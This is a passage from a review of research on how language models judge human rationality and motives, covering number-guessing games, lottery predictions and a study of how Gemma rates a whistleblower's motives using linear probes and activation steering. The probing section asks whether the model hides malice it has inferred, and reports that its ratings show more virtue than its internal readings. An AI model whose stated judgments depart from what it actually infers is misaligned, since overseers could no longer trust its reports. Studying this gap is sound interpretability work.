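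| Target | Opponents | Human average | Best guess against them | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Undergraduates | 27.1 | 13 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Two thirds | Undergraduates | 36.7 | 24 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Two thirds | First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
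| Two thirds | Game theory conference | 19.0 | 12 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Only Llama 4 Maverick was below the best guess in all four games. Against the economics students, the other four models guessed too high, as if they had expected too little reasoning. So the results show that models differ from human players and that one model expected far too much reasoning, but they don't show that models generally overestimate people.

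In the two-player version of the number-guessing game, the lower number always wins, so 0 can't lose. None of the models' explanations included this point, so a low guess may reflect a familiar textbook answer more than a careful estimate of the opponent. Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, found that models reasoned less deeply than people when they played the game against each other.

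Excessive rationality alone doesn't explain other results either. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) lists 15 studies comparing models with people in strategic games, and proposes that models reproduce the textbook solution while people depart from it. But in one of those studies, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. Each player in that game earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so the model was further from the textbook solution than people were.

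Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models classic questions used to study human biases. On questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, larger or newer models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four of six questions, and the older Claude 2 to one. On questions about beliefs, such as estimating probabilities, larger or newer models gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, and its predecessor answered two. The study tested the models' own choices, and a model could choose rationally and still predict correctly that people won't.

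*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o and o1-mini could predict people's choices in lottery games from their age, gender, education and income. Both models predicted more caution than people showed, though o1-mini came closer. This is an error by the first standard, but predicting too much caution is not the same as predicting that people maximise expected value. It is unclear whether current models would repeat the mistakes Liu and colleagues found.

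### Inferring the motive behind a goal

Gambles and games have a clear objective, but people also want to know why someone pursues a goal. A doctor who calls the authorities to report a colleague for fraud clearly wants them to know about it. He might want that because he thinks it is his duty, is worried about patients, expects it to help his career, or hates the colleague. The call is an efficient means in all four cases.

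The observer therefore has to rely heavily on the prior. The behaviour model still matters if some ways of reporting fit one motive better than another. Suppose only two motives are possible, duty and a wish to harm, and the doctor goes to a newspaper.

| Observer | Prior probability of a wish to harm | Chance of going to the press if he wants to harm | Chance of going to the press out of duty | Probability of a wish to harm afterwards |
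|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 10% | 40% | 10% | 31% |
| Charitable prior | 1% | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Sees nothing telling in the choice of a newspaper | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The second and third observers both suspect him less than the first does, but for different reasons. If they learn that he has a grudge and raise their prior to 50%, the second observer's answer rises to 80%, while the third's reaches only 50%.

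Inferring an ordinary goal can also go wrong because of a faulty behaviour model, as in the lottery example, or a faulty prior, as when a language model names the usual goal for a scene regardless of what the person does. An observer may be able to correct a wrong behaviour model by watching more choices. Mistakes about motives are harder to correct this way, because many motives lead to the same choices.

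### Kind to the whistleblower

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) uses a story by Brotzeller and colleagues in which Dr Schmitt bills an insurer for services he never provided. Dr Bauer finds out and either tells nobody or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. In the original studies, people used a scale of 1 to 6 to rate twelve statements about Bauer's motives, three each for duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm.

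Wu and Shi compared 867 of those people with Gemma 4 12B, a model whose internal workings researchers can examine. It answered as 200 simulated respondents for each version of the story, with ages and genders like those of the human sample. When Bauer reported the fraud, Gemma rated his concern for others higher than people did and his self-interest lower, each by about 0.9 to 1.2 points. In every version, it rated his wish to harm 0.5 to 1.0 points lower than people did. It rated duty higher than people did when he went to the authorities or the press, but not when he went to the compliance office, where both ratings were already near the top of the scale.

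Four Claude models from 2026 and five other models from the pair's earlier work also rated Bauer as less selfish and less malicious than people did when he reported. But when Bauer kept quiet, Gemma rated him lower than people did on all four motives, including good ones like duty and concern for others.

Gemma, like people, rated Bauer's wish to harm highest when Bauer went to the press. This fits a charitable prior better than a failure to recognise that going to a newspaper is an effective way to hurt someone, although the study wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

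Rating tasks supply the motives, so Wu and Shi also tested which motives a model gives when none are suggested. They used a parallel story about Stephan, an insurance employee whose colleagues give customers misleading advice. People had explained his behaviour in their own words, and Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to". A wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues appeared in 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers, depending on what Stephan did, and in 0% to 1% of Gemma's.

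When the story mentioned that Stephan had a grudge, Gemma named such a motive in 55% to 93% of completions. A sentence of similar length about him moving an armchair left the figure at 0% to 7%, so the grudge made the difference rather than the extra detail. Nobody showed the grudge version to people, so we don't know whether 93% is too high.

The comparison of free-text answers is less fair than the comparison of ratings. People answered an open question in German and could give several reasons. Gemma completed a set phrase in English, and Wu and Shi kept only its first sentence. A person who wrote "it was his duty, and he never liked them anyway" would count under two motives, and Gemma had less room to add a second. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, sorted all the answers into motives without being told who had written them. Its results for the human answers agreed well with the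 original researchers' (correlation 0.91).

All of this uses the second standard. Bauer and Stephan are fictional, so there are no facts about their motives beyond the story. People may be too quick to suspect whistleblowers. If so, the models' ratings would be more accurate than people's for real whistleblowers.

### Comparing internal readings with ratings

When a model gives a low rating for malice, it may have inferred none, or it may have inferred malice but left it out of its answer, perhaps because it was trained not to accuse people. To find out which, Wu and Shi examined Gemma's internal activations just before it gave a rating.

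1. They wrote 70 everyday events in four versions each, which differed only in the stated motive.
2. For each motive, they trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of Gemma's internal numbers that separates texts with that motive from the others.
3. They applied the probe to the Bauer story just before Gemma's answer.
4. They put the probe's reading and Gemma's rating on a common scale, where 1 is the average for texts that state the motive and 0 is the average for texts that state its opposite. They paired duty with a wish to harm, and concern for others with self-interest.

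If Gemma left malice out of its answers, the reading should be higher than the rating. The table shows the two kinds of report that Wu and Shi had decided in advance to base their conclusions on.

| Motive | Reading, compliance office | Rating, compliance office | Reading, authorities | Rating, authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
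| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The ratings were much higher than the readings for duty and concern, but did not differ reliably from them for self-interest and harm. Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma represents little malice in the first place, and that its ratings indicate more virtue than it represents.

The conclusion about harm has the best support. When the story stated that Bauer wanted to harm Schmitt, the probe's reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01, so the probe can detect the motive. Hinting at a grudge raised the reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. Slight suppression is still possible, because the reading was a little higher than the rating in both columns.

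The self-interest probe is less convincing. Adding a sentence about Bauer and Schmitt competing for a job raised Gemma's rating by 0.50 but the probe's reading by only 0.03. Gemma must have used the rivalry to give its answer, but the probe barely detected it, so the probe might also miss self-interest in the original story.

There is a similar problem with duty. When the story included an explicit statement that Bauer acted from professional duty, the readings were 0.84 to 0.92 and the ratings were 1.41 to 1.44. The gap of about 0.5 to 0.6 was much the same as without that statement, so part of it may come from how the two scales correspond for this story, and not from Gemma exaggerating a duty that it only partly inferred. Wu and Shi disagree, because the original story already got a higher rating for duty than the everyday texts that state it.

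Researchers also changed Gemma's internal numbers directly. Pushing them towards the average for malicious texts brought its ratings of self-interest and harm close to the human level, but also raised its rating of concern, which was already higher than people's. Pushing them away from duty had little effect on the duty rating at first, then made it drop sharply. No single change reproduced the human pattern of ratings.

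Wu and Shi examined the internals of only one fairly small model, using only one story. A linear probe can also miss information that a model stores in another form, so a low reading doesn't prove that Gemma represents no malice.

### Seeing hostile intent where there is none

Psychologists call the opposite error hostile attribution bias. For example, when someone bumps into a boy in a corridor, he is sure it was deliberate. Wu and Shi note that clinical research describes this bias in aggressive children and in paranoia. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (2025) is about using language models to score people's answers to a test for this bias, not about testing the models for it.

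Some evidence suggests that language models can judge people's motives too harshly. When Stephan kept quiet, all of Gemma's completions gave self-interest as a reason, compared with 81% of people's answers. This difference doesn't show that Gemma was wrong, because there is no known motive to check the answers against.

The goals of the figures in an animation are known, so a model's inferences can be checked against them. SIMPLE, a physics-based planning model, made an error by this standard when it mistook competition for obstruction, but it isn't a language model. Vision-language models attributed intention to triangles that were drifting randomly, though not necessarily hostile intention.

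A proper test of language models would use real incidents with an independent record of what happened, such as collisions that an experimenter had staged as accidents or as deliberate shoves. The same model could excuse some shoves and condemn some accidents, and an average rating would hide these errors because they would cancel out.

### What these biases could do in practice

The evidence is most direct for simulated survey respondents, because the studies used models in that role. A company that asked simulated customers whether they would buy insurance might get answers too close to expected value, or too cautious if the models erred as GPT-4o and o1-mini did with the lottery games. A hospital that used simulated staff to predict colleagues' reactions to a whistleblower would probably underestimate how suspicious those colleagues would be.

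The effects described here for assistants and moderators are inferences. An assistant that assumed its user had weighed every option might take a hasty purchase as a sign of what she really wants and recommend more of the same. Some people report others' posts to get a rival banned, and a moderation model that is charitable to anyone who reports wrongdoing could miss this motive unless the rivalry was visible in the conversation. A model with a hostile bias could punish a clumsy joke as harassment. Wu and Shi mention moderation and disputes as uses of language models, but they tested neither.

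How a model should be corrected depends on its use. A simulated respondent should reproduce people's suspicions even when they are unfair, so human ratings are the right target. A moderator trained to match those ratings would learn the same unfairness. Liu and colleagues make a related proposal to train one model to behave as people do and another to behave as people expect.
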